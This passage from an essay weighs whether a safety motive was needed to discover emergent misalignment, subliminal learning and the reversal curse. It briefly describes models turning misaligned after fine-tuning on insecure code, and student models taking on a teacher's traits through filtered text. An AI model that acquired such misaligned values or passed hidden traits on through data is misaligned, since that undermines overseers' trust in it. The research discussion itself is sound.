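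The inference also doesn't extend easily to the other findings. Anyone who tests a model's memory might think of reversing the question, but finding emergent misalignment required training a model to write insecure code and then asking it about human values.

Neither emergent misalignment nor subliminal learning has a known independent discoverer. For emergent misalignment, this absence is weak evidence by itself, because only about three months passed between the discovery and the preprint, after which everyone could read about the result. If other groups would have taken a year on average to publish it, there was a 78% chance that none would do so in those three months. Nobody reported the effect in the longer period before the discovery, although suitable models were available, and this is better evidence that finding it took an unusual question. But someone could ask that question without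 fearing AI risk. A company that checked whether its new coding assistant was still polite to customers might have found the same effect.

Chance also played a part more than once. Evans says his group found the effect of outdated bird names by accident too, while trying to understand other strange results. A group that keeps asking fine-tuned models unrelated questions is likely to make more such discoveries by chance, whatever its reasons for asking.

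Earlier research on distillation had come close to finding subliminal learning, but its students learned from a teacher's full probabilities instead of from filtered text. One of the subliminal learning researchers defended the theorem on the forum against a reader who thought it unsurprising. He had asked two language models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, whether a student that takes one step towards a slightly altered copy of itself could end up further from that copy on other inputs. Both answered that it could, which he considered wrong. Two chatbots' answers are weak evidence of what experts would expect, and he agreed that he would not have predicted the experimental results from the theorem alone.

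Someone studying distillation might have found the effect eventually. But without the strict filtering that the safety concern prompted, they could have attributed the student model's new preference to ordinary hints in the text. The safety motive therefore seems harder to replace for subliminal learning than for the reversal curse.
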